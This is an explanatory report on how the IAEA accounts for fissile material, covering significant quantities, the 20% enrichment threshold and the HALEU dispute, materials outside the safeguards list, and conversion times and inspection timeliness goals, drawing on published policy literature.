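# IAEA material accountancy and the significant quantity: how nuclear safeguards count fissile material, and what remains to verify without it

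## What nuclear safeguards verify, and why they follow the material

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep their commitments on nuclear material and facilities. The IAEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, began work in 1957 to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and check that they stay peaceful. Most of the checking resembles bookkeeping. A state reports how much uranium, plutonium and thorium it holds, and where. Inspectors compare these reports with the plants' records, then count, weigh and measure the material. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium of the right kind, so a government that wants one must either divert material it has declared or make some without declaring it.

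People who want to control newer technologies, including artificial intelligence, often use nuclear safeguards as a model. Whether the model would work for them depends on which properties of uranium and plutonium let inspectors count those materials.

### The material

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. This chain reaction drives both reactors and bombs. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls isotopes (variants of an element that differ in their number of neutrons) fissile if neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split them. The most important fissile isotopes are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 and 99.3% uranium-238, which is not fissile because only fast neutrons split it.

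Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 above its natural 0.7%. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants have to separate them by their small difference in mass, usually by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it through long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium below 20% as low-enriched and uranium at 20% or above as high-enriched. Uranium's physical properties don't change abruptly at 20%, and the same type of machine can enrich it to levels below or above that threshold.

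Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but any reactor fuelled with uranium makes it. A uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel among fission products so radioactive that nobody can handle the fuel without heavy shielding. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium and leftover uranium from those fission products. Some countries reprocess spent fuel to recycle the plutonium into new fuel, and a weapons programme would use the same chemistry to get plutonium for bombs. Reactors can also turn thorium, another heavy metal, into fissile uranium-233.

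The IAEA sorts these materials by how much processing they still need before they can be used in a weapon. Direct-use material (plutonium, uranium-233 and high-enriched uranium) needs no further enrichment or irradiation, while indirect-use material (low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium, and thorium) needs one or the other. The IAEA draws this boundary cautiously, counting plutonium in spent fuel as direct-use even though it must still be reprocessed. To reflect that extra step, it divides direct-use material into irradiated and unirradiated. The direct-use category excludes plutonium only if it contains 80% or more plutonium-238. A material's category determines how small a loss inspectors must be able to detect, and how soon. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium and ten tonnes for natural uranium.

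### The treaty and the agreements

The legal duty comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, belong to it as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful nuclear activities (Article III). Article III also bars all parties from exporting such material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply.

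Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty confirms the right of all parties to develop civil nuclear energy, and many governments read that right as including enrichment and reprocessing. Safeguards therefore have to monitor the material that passes through enrichment and reprocessing plants rather than forbid the plants themselves.

Each state concludes its own comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a template called INFCIRC/153 that the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1971. Older agreements covered particular items, such as a reactor that one country sold to another. The IAEA (1985) explained in *IAEA Safeguards: Implementation at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* that safeguards under INFCIRC/153 apply mainly to nuclear material rather than facilities, and that the state accepts safeguards on all of its nuclear material.

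The drafters deliberately left two openings. The normal procedures do not cover mines or ore, and begin only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not prohibit, such as submarine propulsion, if it makes an arrangement with the IAEA and pledges not to use the material in explosives.

In a state with a comprehensive agreement the IAEA pursues three objectives:

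- to detect diversion of declared material from declared sites
- to detect undeclared production or processing at declared sites
- to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state

Diversion means removing nuclear material from peaceful use for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so the IAEA does not have to prove what anyone did with missing material. Undeclared production would include secretly irradiating extra uranium in a safeguarded reactor and removing it for its plutonium. Undeclared activities would include running a secret enrichment plant on uranium that was never reported.

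As late as 1985, the IAEA held that its Statute did not let it look for clandestine activity in member states. It could only check that the facilities open to it had no hidden flow of material to other facilities. In the 1990s it learned of undeclared material and sites in states with comprehensive agreements, most famously Iraq. It now interprets those agreements as covering everything a state should have declared, and the Additional Protocol of 1997 gives it wider access in states that accept it. Accountancy is far better at detecting the diversion of declared material than at finding undeclared material or activities, because an account can show a loss only of material that someone entered in it.

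### An auditor without force

The IAEA's 1985 description of itself as an "objective international auditor" still fits. The plant operator measures the material and keeps the records. A national authority compiles the records and reports to the IAEA, which then examines the records and takes its own measurements.

Safeguards start from the assumption that diversion is possible in any country. The IAEA compared this to airport security, where staff screen every bag without suspecting any particular passenger. Inspectors look for anomalies, such as a missing item, a tampered seal, inconsistent documents or refused access, rather than expecting to catch someone in the act. Most anomalies have innocent causes, such as a recording or measurement error, and the IAEA follows up each one before drawing a conclusion. A clean finding means that inspectors found no sign of diversion using methods that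 would probably have revealed it.

If inspections point to a possible violation, the Director General informs the Board of Governors. If the Board finds the evidence strong enough to require an answer from the state, it reports the matter to the member states and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. The Board can also make this report when the IAEA cannot verify that no material was diverted, so a state does not avoid being reported by keeping inspectors out. Governments then decide how to respond. The IAEA can cut off its own assistance and suspend a member's privileges, but it has no troops and no power to seize material. Its role is to warn other states, and how well the warning deters diversion depends on what those states would do in response.

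The IAEA is small for what it covers. It has put its safeguards staff at around 870, including about 275 inspectors whom it regularly sends into the field. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Much of the monitoring relies on cameras and seals while inspectors are away. The IAEA reported that in 2023 its staff spent 14,302 days in the field, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and verified 26,000 seals.

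The conclusions for 2024 differed by type of agreement.

| Agreement | States | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol, evaluation still open | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, without Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
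| Comprehensive, with the original small quantities protocol | 15 | No conclusion |
| Item-specific (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

A small quantities protocol suspends most procedures for states with little or no nuclear material. The original 1974 version also suspends inspections, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions for states where that version is still in force. As the top row shows, only 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements received the full statement that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. For most of the others, the IAEA concluded only that the declared material was in peaceful use.

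The figures for 2025 look much the same. The IAEA again applied safeguards in 190 states, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian report by elbalad.news on the agency's annual statement. It drew conclusions for 179 of them, and the number with the full statement stayed at 75. The number of facilities and other locations passed 1,400, and the agency carried out just under 3,000 verifications in the field. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives 191 states for the same year, which is also the number the IAEA listed as having agreements in force in June 2025. The extra state is probably North Korea, which has an agreement on paper but has admitted no inspectors since 2009.

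### Why the material became the control point

The idea of controlling the bomb through its material is older than the IAEA. Early in 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, how the world might control atomic energy. Most of the work was done by a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the board's most influential member. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came out that March.

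Lilienthal's board thought little of a treaty that only outlawed bombs and sent inspectors to police national nuclear industries. Producing atomic power and making a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to guess at motives. But the board saw a starting point for control, because both require uranium. No other substance found in nature in useful amounts can start and sustain a chain reaction, and thorium becomes useful only with the help of material derived from uranium. Whoever controlled uranium from the mine onward would not need to watch every laboratory.

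The board therefore proposed an international authority that would control the mines and run the dangerous plants itself. A government caught mining or enriching uranium on its own would then be in breach, whatever its stated purpose. The United States presented an altered version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

The system that eventually developed keeps the board's premise about uranium but not its remedy. States and companies own the plants and the IAEA audits them, which is closer to the arrangement the board considered inadequate. The board's objection still applies, because the dangerous activity at a lawful enrichment plant is legal, and inspectors can test only whether the plant works as declared and its product goes to its recorded destination.

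Controlling material would achieve little if the hard part of building a bomb were discovering its secret design. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested this in the 1960s with its Nth Country Experiment. A few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons background tried to design a nuclear explosive from published literature alone. By 1967 they had produced a design on paper that the laboratory's specialists considered credible.

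The experiment is thin evidence of how easily a country could build a bomb, because the team was tiny and able, had a helpful laboratory behind it, and didn't have to manufacture anything. It matters here because it assumed that the fissile material was available. The physicists gained their knowledge by reading and calculating, but they could not have obtained plutonium that way. The experiment suggests, but does not prove, that design knowledge was not the main barrier even sixty years ago.

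Nuclear safeguards follow fissile material because every known route to a nuclear weapon needs it, it is hard to make, processing leaves its total amount unchanged, and an outsider can measure it.

No known nuclear weapon works without fissile material, and even a hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set it off. Neptunium and americium come closest to being exceptions, because the IAEA's Statute lists neither as nuclear material, yet both have drawn attention as possible alternatives for an explosive. In 1999 the IAEA's Board judged the risk from neptunium considerably lower than that from uranium or plutonium, and the risk from americium practically nil, and it set up a scheme to monitor both. Both form in irradiated reactor fuel, so making them still requires uranium.

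Direct-use material is hard to make, which keeps the number of places worth watching low enough for 275 inspectors to monitor. A state needs either an enrichment plant or a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and all of them depend on specialised equipment whose export the supplier countries control.

Nuclear material can be accounted for because chemical and physical processing conserves it. A plant can turn uranium from gas to powder to pellet without changing the number of uranium atoms, so whatever comes in must go out, stay in stock or end up in waste. Only nuclear reactions and radioactive decay alter the total, and physicists can calculate both. Plutonium-241, for example, loses half its atoms in a little over 14 years. Opening stock plus receipts minus shipments, with those corrections, should therefore equal the stock on hand. Designs cannot be accounted for this way, because an owner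 can hand over a copy and keep the original.

Measurement lets a foreign inspector check the accounts. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation whose energies identify the isotopes, so an inspector with a detector can check a closed container without trusting its label. A laboratory can analyse a small sample more exactly. In 2023 the IAEA used 1,056 radiation detectors and collected 565 samples of nuclear material. But no measurement is exact, and some material always clings to pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure. An inspector can therefore never show that nothing is missing, only that any loss is probably smaller than some chosen amount.

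## How much material counts as a significant quantity

The IAEA defines a significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". The amount depends on the type of material.

| Material | Category | One SQ |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Direct-use | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg |
| High-enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
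| Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 tonnes |

The values for enriched uranium count only the uranium-235, so the total weight depends on the enrichment. In ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 4%, 75 kg of uranium-235 is contained in 1,875 kg of uranium. Inspectors at a plant that makes such fuel are therefore trying to detect a loss of nearly two tonnes. The ten-tonne value for natural uranium is roughly the 75 kg value expressed as total weight, since ten tonnes at 0.7% contain about 70 kg of uranium-235.

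An SQ differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction under given physical conditions. The IAEA's values allow for the material a state would unavoidably lose while converting what it had diverted and shaping it into parts, so a state that diverted 8 kg of plutonium would end up with less than 8 kg in a finished weapon.

At each facility, the IAEA aims to be able to conclude that nobody diverted one SQ or more during the accounting period, and that nobody secretly used the plant to produce or separate direct-use material. It uses the same unit when it maps the routes by which a state could acquire a weapon, since each route ends with one SQ of metal. The IAEA may treat even a single removal of less than one SQ as an abrupt diversion if the amount is a large fraction of the plant's declared stock.

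### Where the numbers came from

The 1971 template for safeguards agreements, INFCIRC/153, made the timely detection of diverted "significant quantities" the objective of safeguards, but its drafters didn't define the phrase. That job went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts whom the IAEA's Director General appoints. The panel dates from 1975, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

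In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the physicist Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, recounts that the panel of experts decided the objective needed four numbers: the quantity that counts as significant, the time within which inspectors should detect its loss, the probability of detecting it, and the tolerable rate of false alarms. The panel submitted values in 1977, describing them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating the results, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms.

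The provisional figures have lasted almost half a century. The IAEA's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980, already gave 25 kg for high-enriched and 75 kg for low-enriched uranium. Much of the reasoning behind the system is still obscure. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, wrote about its "murky origins" in an article on a newly declassified document from nearly 50 years ago. CND Salisbury's *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk* (2025) includes the article's opening.

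The SQ values appear in the IAEA's glossary, which the agency says has no legal status, and not in INFCIRC/153. Changing an SQ should therefore not require governments to renegotiate their agreements, but they would have to pay for any extra inspections.

### The case for lower values

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, says it is incorrect to treat the SQ as the minimum amount of material a bomb needs, as many writers do. Kuperman and colleagues, for instance, explain it as the estimated minimum a state or group would need to build one. Moore points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

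Writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council in 1995, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued that the IAEA's significant quantities for direct-use material had no valid technical basis and should be cut to about one-eighth of their values. Cochran repeated the claim in 2005. The council estimated that even a state with little technical skill could make a weapon from less than one significant quantity.

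The wording of the IAEA's definition supports the critics' case. If a state could build a device from 4 kg of plutonium, the possibility "cannot be excluded" at 4 kg, so a literal reader would put the threshold there or lower. The allowance for processing losses justifies some margin above the amount in a finished weapon, but it is hard to see how it could justify the factor of eight that Cochran's estimates imply.

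Cochran also found an inconsistency between the two uranium values. A stock of 375 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one SQ by the low-enriched measure, but further enrichment would turn it into about three SQs of high-enriched uranium. Inspectors could therefore meet their goal for low-enriched uranium and still miss a loss equivalent to more than two SQs of direct-use material. The higher value for low-enriched uranium makes sense only because a state would need an enrichment plant, and time to run it, before it could use the diverted material.

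The best argument for keeping the current values is that lowering them would be difficult in practice. Moore estimates that a plutonium value of 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. He argues that because the IAEA is chronically short of money, any change becomes a political dispute among the governments that would have to pay for it. Cochran observed in 2005 that tight resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the IAEA's own goals called for.

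A smaller SQ would also make visits longer, because inspectors would have to check more items each time. Suppose a store holds 100 identical cans, each containing 1 kg of plutonium, and inspectors want a 90% chance of finding at least one emptied can. With an SQ of 8 kg, a state must empty eight cans to obtain one SQ, and inspectors need to check 25 cans at random. With an SQ of 4 kg, the state needs to empty only four cans, and inspectors must check 44. With an SQ of 1 kg, one-eighth of today's value, the state needs to empty only one can, and inspectors must check 90.

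More staff could do that work, but plants that process plutonium as liquid or powder are a harder case, because measurement error there can already hide more than one SQ. Kuperman and colleagues report that the IAEA conceded it could not reach the detection probability its advisers had recommended at such plants, and adopted a weaker goal based on what instruments could achieve. Lowering the SQ would not improve the instruments, so the official goal would become even harder to meet.

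Cochran's argument concerns how little material a weapon needs, while Moore's concerns what inspectors have the resources to look for, so neither really answers the other. The 8 kg figure is best understood as a planning number that has to take both into account. Moore concedes that if a state can build a weapon from less material than inspectors are trying to detect, the system arguably has a gap, and he wants governments to keep reassessing whether they can accept it.

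### The 20% line

At 20% enrichment, the SQ for uranium drops from 75 kg of uranium-235 to 25 kg, so the same mass of uranium-235 counts for three times as many SQs as it would just below that threshold.

The IAEA's own rules, in INFCIRC/153, define a smoother measure called the effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The following figures compare the two measures for 100 kg of uranium.

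| Enrichment | Number of SQs | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 19.75% | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 81 |

*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the step at 20% to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. The United States wanted to export research reactors under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, and government policy required their fuel to be "of less than weapons grade", a term that nobody had officially defined.

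Hafstad held that no foreign country should receive enough material for even one small nuclear explosive. He considered uranium enriched up to 10% safe in any quantity. Between 10 and 20%, he considered it safe only if a country's total holding stayed below a cap, which fell as the enrichment rose. He went as high as 20% because reactors limited to that level would be only slightly more expensive or less useful.

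The cap didn't last. Hafstad had expected most customers to want very small reactors, but US firms sold larger ones, and the fuel for a single reactor could come close to the limit. In 1958 the United States gave up the 20% ceiling as well and began exporting weapon-grade uranium for research reactors, almost 18 tons by 1978. That year, worried about proliferation, it started a programme to convert the reactors to fuel below 20%. Brown and Glaser note that the enrichment limit came back without the cap on quantity that had justified it. By 1980 an IAEA-led international study was describing 20% as a "fully adequate isotopic barrier" to weapons use.

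For decades the missing cap mattered little, because few reactors used uranium enriched to between 10 and 20%, and most of those were small research reactors. Nuclear engineers call this material high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. Many of the power reactors now under development need it, usually enriched to 19.75%. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) puts the amounts they need at hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes.

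Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that the practical limit for weapons lies below 20%, so one of these reactors might hold enough fuel for a bomb. The five scientists included Richard Garwin, a longtime US government adviser on nuclear weapons. Besides their own estimates from open sources, they cited 1984 testimony to Congress by J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Mark had said that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10%.

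US security rules nevertheless exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below 20%, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did the same in 1979. Why regulators set aside the earlier findings is unclear, because the details are classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators thought thieves were unlikely to rob several research reactors at once. They add that the industry panel that shaped the rules expected future reactors to run on plutonium, which would have made the risk from HALEU look minor by comparison.

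They asked Congress to commission a new study by the weapons laboratories, with independent review. In the meantime, they favoured limiting power reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12% enrichment. If reactors did use higher enrichments, they wanted the strictest level of protection against theft for any amount large enough to matter for a weapon. Current rules never require that level for HALEU, no matter how much a site holds. They warned that without such limits, a country could legally build up a stockpile that left it days away from a bomb.

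The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, argued in an open letter that research reactors had used HALEU for over 60 years "with no evidence of attempted diversion or misuse", and that the article ignored how well existing safeguards worked. It also objected to the suggestion that the United States might lower the threshold on its own. The society accepted that the proliferation risks "merit careful consideration", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA Administrator responds to Science story on weaponizable HALEU*, but it trusted existing international arrangements to deal with them.

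The 60-year record is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes largely from research reactors, while the dispute is about power reactors that would hold far more material. A clean record with small stocks shows that safeguards can track the material, but not how attractive a stock of several tonnes would be to a government that wanted a weapon.

Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, make a better objection. They argue that a conceivable weapon is not enough to determine where the enrichment limit should be. In their view, governments should look for a limit that permits useful reactors while keeping the proliferation risk acceptable, and a lower one would significantly hinder nuclear technology. Hafstad reasoned similarly in 1954, but his calculation also included a limit on quantity. Anyone who repeats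 it today has to decide how to treat reactors that need tonnes of material.

Jill Hruby responded for the US government as head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works against proliferation. Hruby (2025), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, noted that all the published articles, for and against, recommended that her agency evaluate the risk. She said that it had regularly done so, mostly in classified reports, and was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Outsiders cannot settle the technical question while those classified reports, the main evidence, remain secret.

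The US Department of Energy has awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build HALEU production capacity, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in August 2026 that estimates of demand vary and that supply may fall short in the near term. *DNN Sentinel* (2026), from NNSA's nonproliferation office, describes diluting the government's existing surplus of high-enriched uranium to HALEU for industry. This removes material that everyone agrees is usable in weapons, but adds to the stock of HALEU that Kemp and colleagues worry about.

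A reactor core with five tonnes of uranium enriched to 19.75% contains about 990 kg of uranium-235, which the IAEA now counts as 13 SQs of indirect-use material. If the IAEA lowered the 20% enrichment threshold and reclassified this uranium as direct-use, the same core would count as nearly 40 SQs, and inspectors would have to check it more often.

### Materials outside the list

An SQ exists only for materials on a list. *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty* (1999) notes that safeguards agreements use the term "nuclear material", not "fissile material". Article XX of the IAEA's Statute defines nuclear material by naming uranium, plutonium and thorium in various forms. The list excludes neptunium and americium, the two elements that the IAEA monitors separately because they could be used in an explosive.

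Their absence left a legal gap. WISE International's *Nuclear weapons from nuclear waste* cites a warning by the analyst David Albright that a reprocessing or waste plant could extract both elements while complying fully with its safeguards obligations. A state without nuclear weapons could then build up a stock that inspectors had no right to verify.

The Statute lets the IAEA's Board of Governors add other fissionable materials to the list, but under INFCIRC/153 an addition binds a state only once that state accepts it. The IAEA would have needed each government's acceptance, and those with the most to hide could have held out longest. WISE International, a campaign group, reported that listing the materials was likely to take time and that the IAEA planned closer monitoring in the meantime.

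The Board considered papers on neptunium and americium in 1998 and 1999 and chose monitoring. Under the resulting scheme, the IAEA collects information about separated neptunium and americium from the states concerned. It also carries out "flowsheet verification" at plants that hold material containing either element and could separate it. Inspectors confirm that the plant runs its process as declared, to guard against the state secretly accumulating a separated stock.

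This check is much lighter than accountancy. The IAEA has set no SQ for either element, so inspectors have no fixed amount whose loss they must be able to detect. They watch for separation instead, which is reasonable if the Board was right to rate the risk from both elements as low.

The IAEA could manage with such a light scheme partly because the two elements are found in irradiated fuel. In states with comprehensive agreements, that fuel was already under safeguards because of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors already had access to the declared plants where a state could separate the two elements. If scientists had instead found a weapon material that did not come from uranium or plutonium, the IAEA would have had no legal definition that covered it and no inspectors at the places that made it.

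## How quickly a diversion must be detected

Inspectors need to detect the diversion of a significant quantity quickly. If they find in December that 8 kg of plutonium disappeared in January, the state may have had a finished weapon since February. The IAEA therefore estimates how long a state would need to turn each form of nuclear material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. These estimates, called conversion times, help determine how often inspectors check the stock.

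### From the material to the inspection date

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary lists the conversion times and the agency's deadlines for detection, known as timeliness goals. The 2022 edition gives the same conversion times.

| Form of the material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
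| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The time a state needs to turn diverted material into weapon components grows with the number of steps left. A state that starts with metal only has to cast and machine it. If it starts with an oxide or another compound, it must first reduce the compound to metal. Irradiated fuel must be reprocessed before that, and low-enriched uranium must be enriched further.

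The IAEA's rule in 2001 was that the time to detection "should correspond approximately" to the conversion time. In practice, each detection goal is at or above the top of the conversion time range, and the goal for metal is three to four times the conversion time. James Larrimore, a retired IAEA official who helped write its inspection rules, says in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the agency kept these goals for 40 years with one change, for spent fuel at reactors.

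These goals determine how often inspectors visit. Most facilities take a full physical inventory once a year, and inspectors verify it. That yearly check is enough for indirect-use material. Irradiated direct-use material needs three interim inspections between annual inventories, and unirradiated direct-use material needs eleven. The goal for unirradiated uranium therefore changes from yearly to monthly when enrichment rises from 19.75% to 20%.

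The standard schedule for a light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, was four visits a year because the spent fuel contains plutonium. The fresh fuel alone, usually low-enriched uranium, would justify only one.

INFCIRC/153 also limits how much inspection a state must accept. A facility with no more than 5 effective kilograms of material gets at most one routine inspection a year. For uranium enriched to 4%, 5 effective kilograms is about 3.1 tonnes, or 1.7 SQs. Reactors and sealed stores get at most 50 person-days of inspection a year, where a person-day is up to eight hours of access by one inspector. Monthly visits to a sealed plutonium store could therefore average only about four person-days each.

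Plants that process plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, have a much higher limit. The limit is 30 person-days times the square root of the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms, and it never falls below 450 person-days. A plant with 10,000 effective kilograms could receive 3,000 person-days of inspection a year, or ten inspectors working 300 days each. At that level, inspectors can watch the plant continuously rather than visit once a month.

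### What the conversion times assume

In estimating conversion times, the IAEA assumes that all the necessary conversion and manufacturing plants exist and that the state has tested its processes, for example by making dummy parts from a substitute material. It also assumes that the state has built, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. The estimates leave out the time to transport the diverted material to the plant and to assemble the weapon.

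The assumption is thus that a state already has the knowledge, has finished its preparations, and lacks only the material. This is cautious but sensible, because a workshop that machines dummy parts may hold no nuclear material and so not appear in the accounts. The IAEA applied the same assumption to every state in the Safeguards Criteria, the inspection rules it developed between 1988 and 1995, because it held that it could not rule out such preparations anywhere.

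Cochran checked the figure of 7 to 10 days against the history of Little Boy, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. He estimated that the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had not produced enough uranium for the bomb before 14 July 1945. Delivery to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos took about two days, and the last finished parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July. Los Alamos therefore made those parts in nine days or less.

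The comparison loosely supports the IAEA's figure. Uranium had been reaching Los Alamos in batches for about a year, so the nine days cover only the last parts of the bomb. But Little Boy needed more uranium and more parts than the implosion design that the IAEA's 25 kg figure implies.

Cochran considered three weeks too long for compounds, because a small laboratory could turn several SQs of plutonium compound into metal in a few days. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of slides critical of the IAEA's guidelines, likewise gives 7 to 10 days for fresh mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides.

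Preparation makes the largest difference for spent fuel. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study which concluded that a state could have a small, crude reprocessing plant running four to six months after starting construction, and could produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week later. The IAEA's estimate of one to three months for irradiated fuel applies only to a state that already has such a plant, so a state without one would take considerably longer. How much that extra time helps inspectors depends on whether anyone notices the construction.

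### Sudden and gradual diversion

A state could remove one SQ in a single action, which the IAEA calls abrupt diversion. In protracted diversion, it would take small amounts that add up to one SQ over an accounting period. For example, a state diverting 8 kg of plutonium in equal portions over a year would remove about 670 g each month.

Inspectors use interim inspections to look for abrupt diversion. If a state has taken a fuel assembly or several cans of plutonium, counting the items should reveal that some are missing. A loss of a few hundred grams from a plant full of powder and liquid would be much harder to notice, so the IAEA tries to detect it by evaluating the plant's account, or material balance, for the whole period.

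The timeliness goals apply only to abrupt diversion. A gradual diversion that began just after one annual inventory could continue for most of a year before the next inventory. The state would take longer to accumulate a full SQ, but it could convert each portion as it arrived, much as Los Alamos did with its batches of uranium. After the last portion arrived, the state might need only a few more days to finish converting the material.

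Operators can detect a diversion sooner by closing the material balance more often. Gupta, Bicking and Koutsouvelis (1985), in *Investigations on Detection Sensitivity of the NRTA Method*, used computer simulations to test this for reprocessing plants of different sizes, with abrupt and protracted diversion as the two extremes. Under some operating conditions, frequent balances improved both the detection time and the smallest detectable loss by a factor of 10 to 20 compared with annual inventories. The gain depended on the plant and the pattern of diversion.

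The IAEA's inspection goal for each facility has a quantity component, which covers the whole accounting period, and a timeliness component, which covers abrupt diversion during the year. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2017), the agency in practice gives more weight to the quantity component. It would rather establish reliably that nothing significant went missing over the year than meet every interim deadline.

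### Whether a month is soon enough

Suppose inspectors visit a store of plutonium metal every 30 days, and the state removes 8 kg the day after a visit. By the IAEA's estimate, the weapon parts could be ready by day 11, but inspectors would not discover the loss until day 30.

Cochran called it puzzling that the detection goal for metal was so much longer than the conversion time. He also argued that shortening the goal to match would not solve the problem, because 7 to 10 days is far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a weapon. He thought IAEA staff could not prepare their report to the Board of Governors in that time, let alone get the matter to the Security Council. The Nuclear Policy 101 slides conclude that for metal and fresh mixed-oxide fuel, "timely detection is not possible".

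Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the warning is for. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, describes the goals as a measure of whether the IAEA can detect a diversion within the minimum time needed to make a bomb. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center goes further, calling for detection "in time for preventive action to be taken". Larrimore also thinks inspectors should warn the Board early enough for governments to act. Monthly inspections of metal meet neither standard if the state has made all the preparations the IAEA assumes.

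Cochran's criticism holds even though the IAEA's advisers offered the detection goals, like the SQ values, only as planning guidelines. Timely detection is the stated objective of the agreements, and an inspection schedule that cannot achieve it for the most dangerous material is inadequate, whatever its legal status. Missing a deadline is not in itself evidence of diversion, as FDD points out. In Iran, for example, verification has been overdue since 2025, so the IAEA cannot say what has happened to the material.

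Deterrence is a better defence. INFCIRC/153 aims to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection", and a government may hold back if it expects to be exposed soon after building its first weapon. It can also be caught sooner if it cannot predict the next visit. If inspections fall on random days, on average once every 30 days, the chance of at least one in a given ten-day period is about 29%. With fixed monthly dates, a state that starts the day after a visit faces no inspection in the first ten days.

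The agreements allow the IAEA to carry out some routine inspections without notice. For others, it must give at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week elsewhere. The 29% also rests on the assumption that an inspector who arrives in time would notice the loss, so the real chance of detection is lower.

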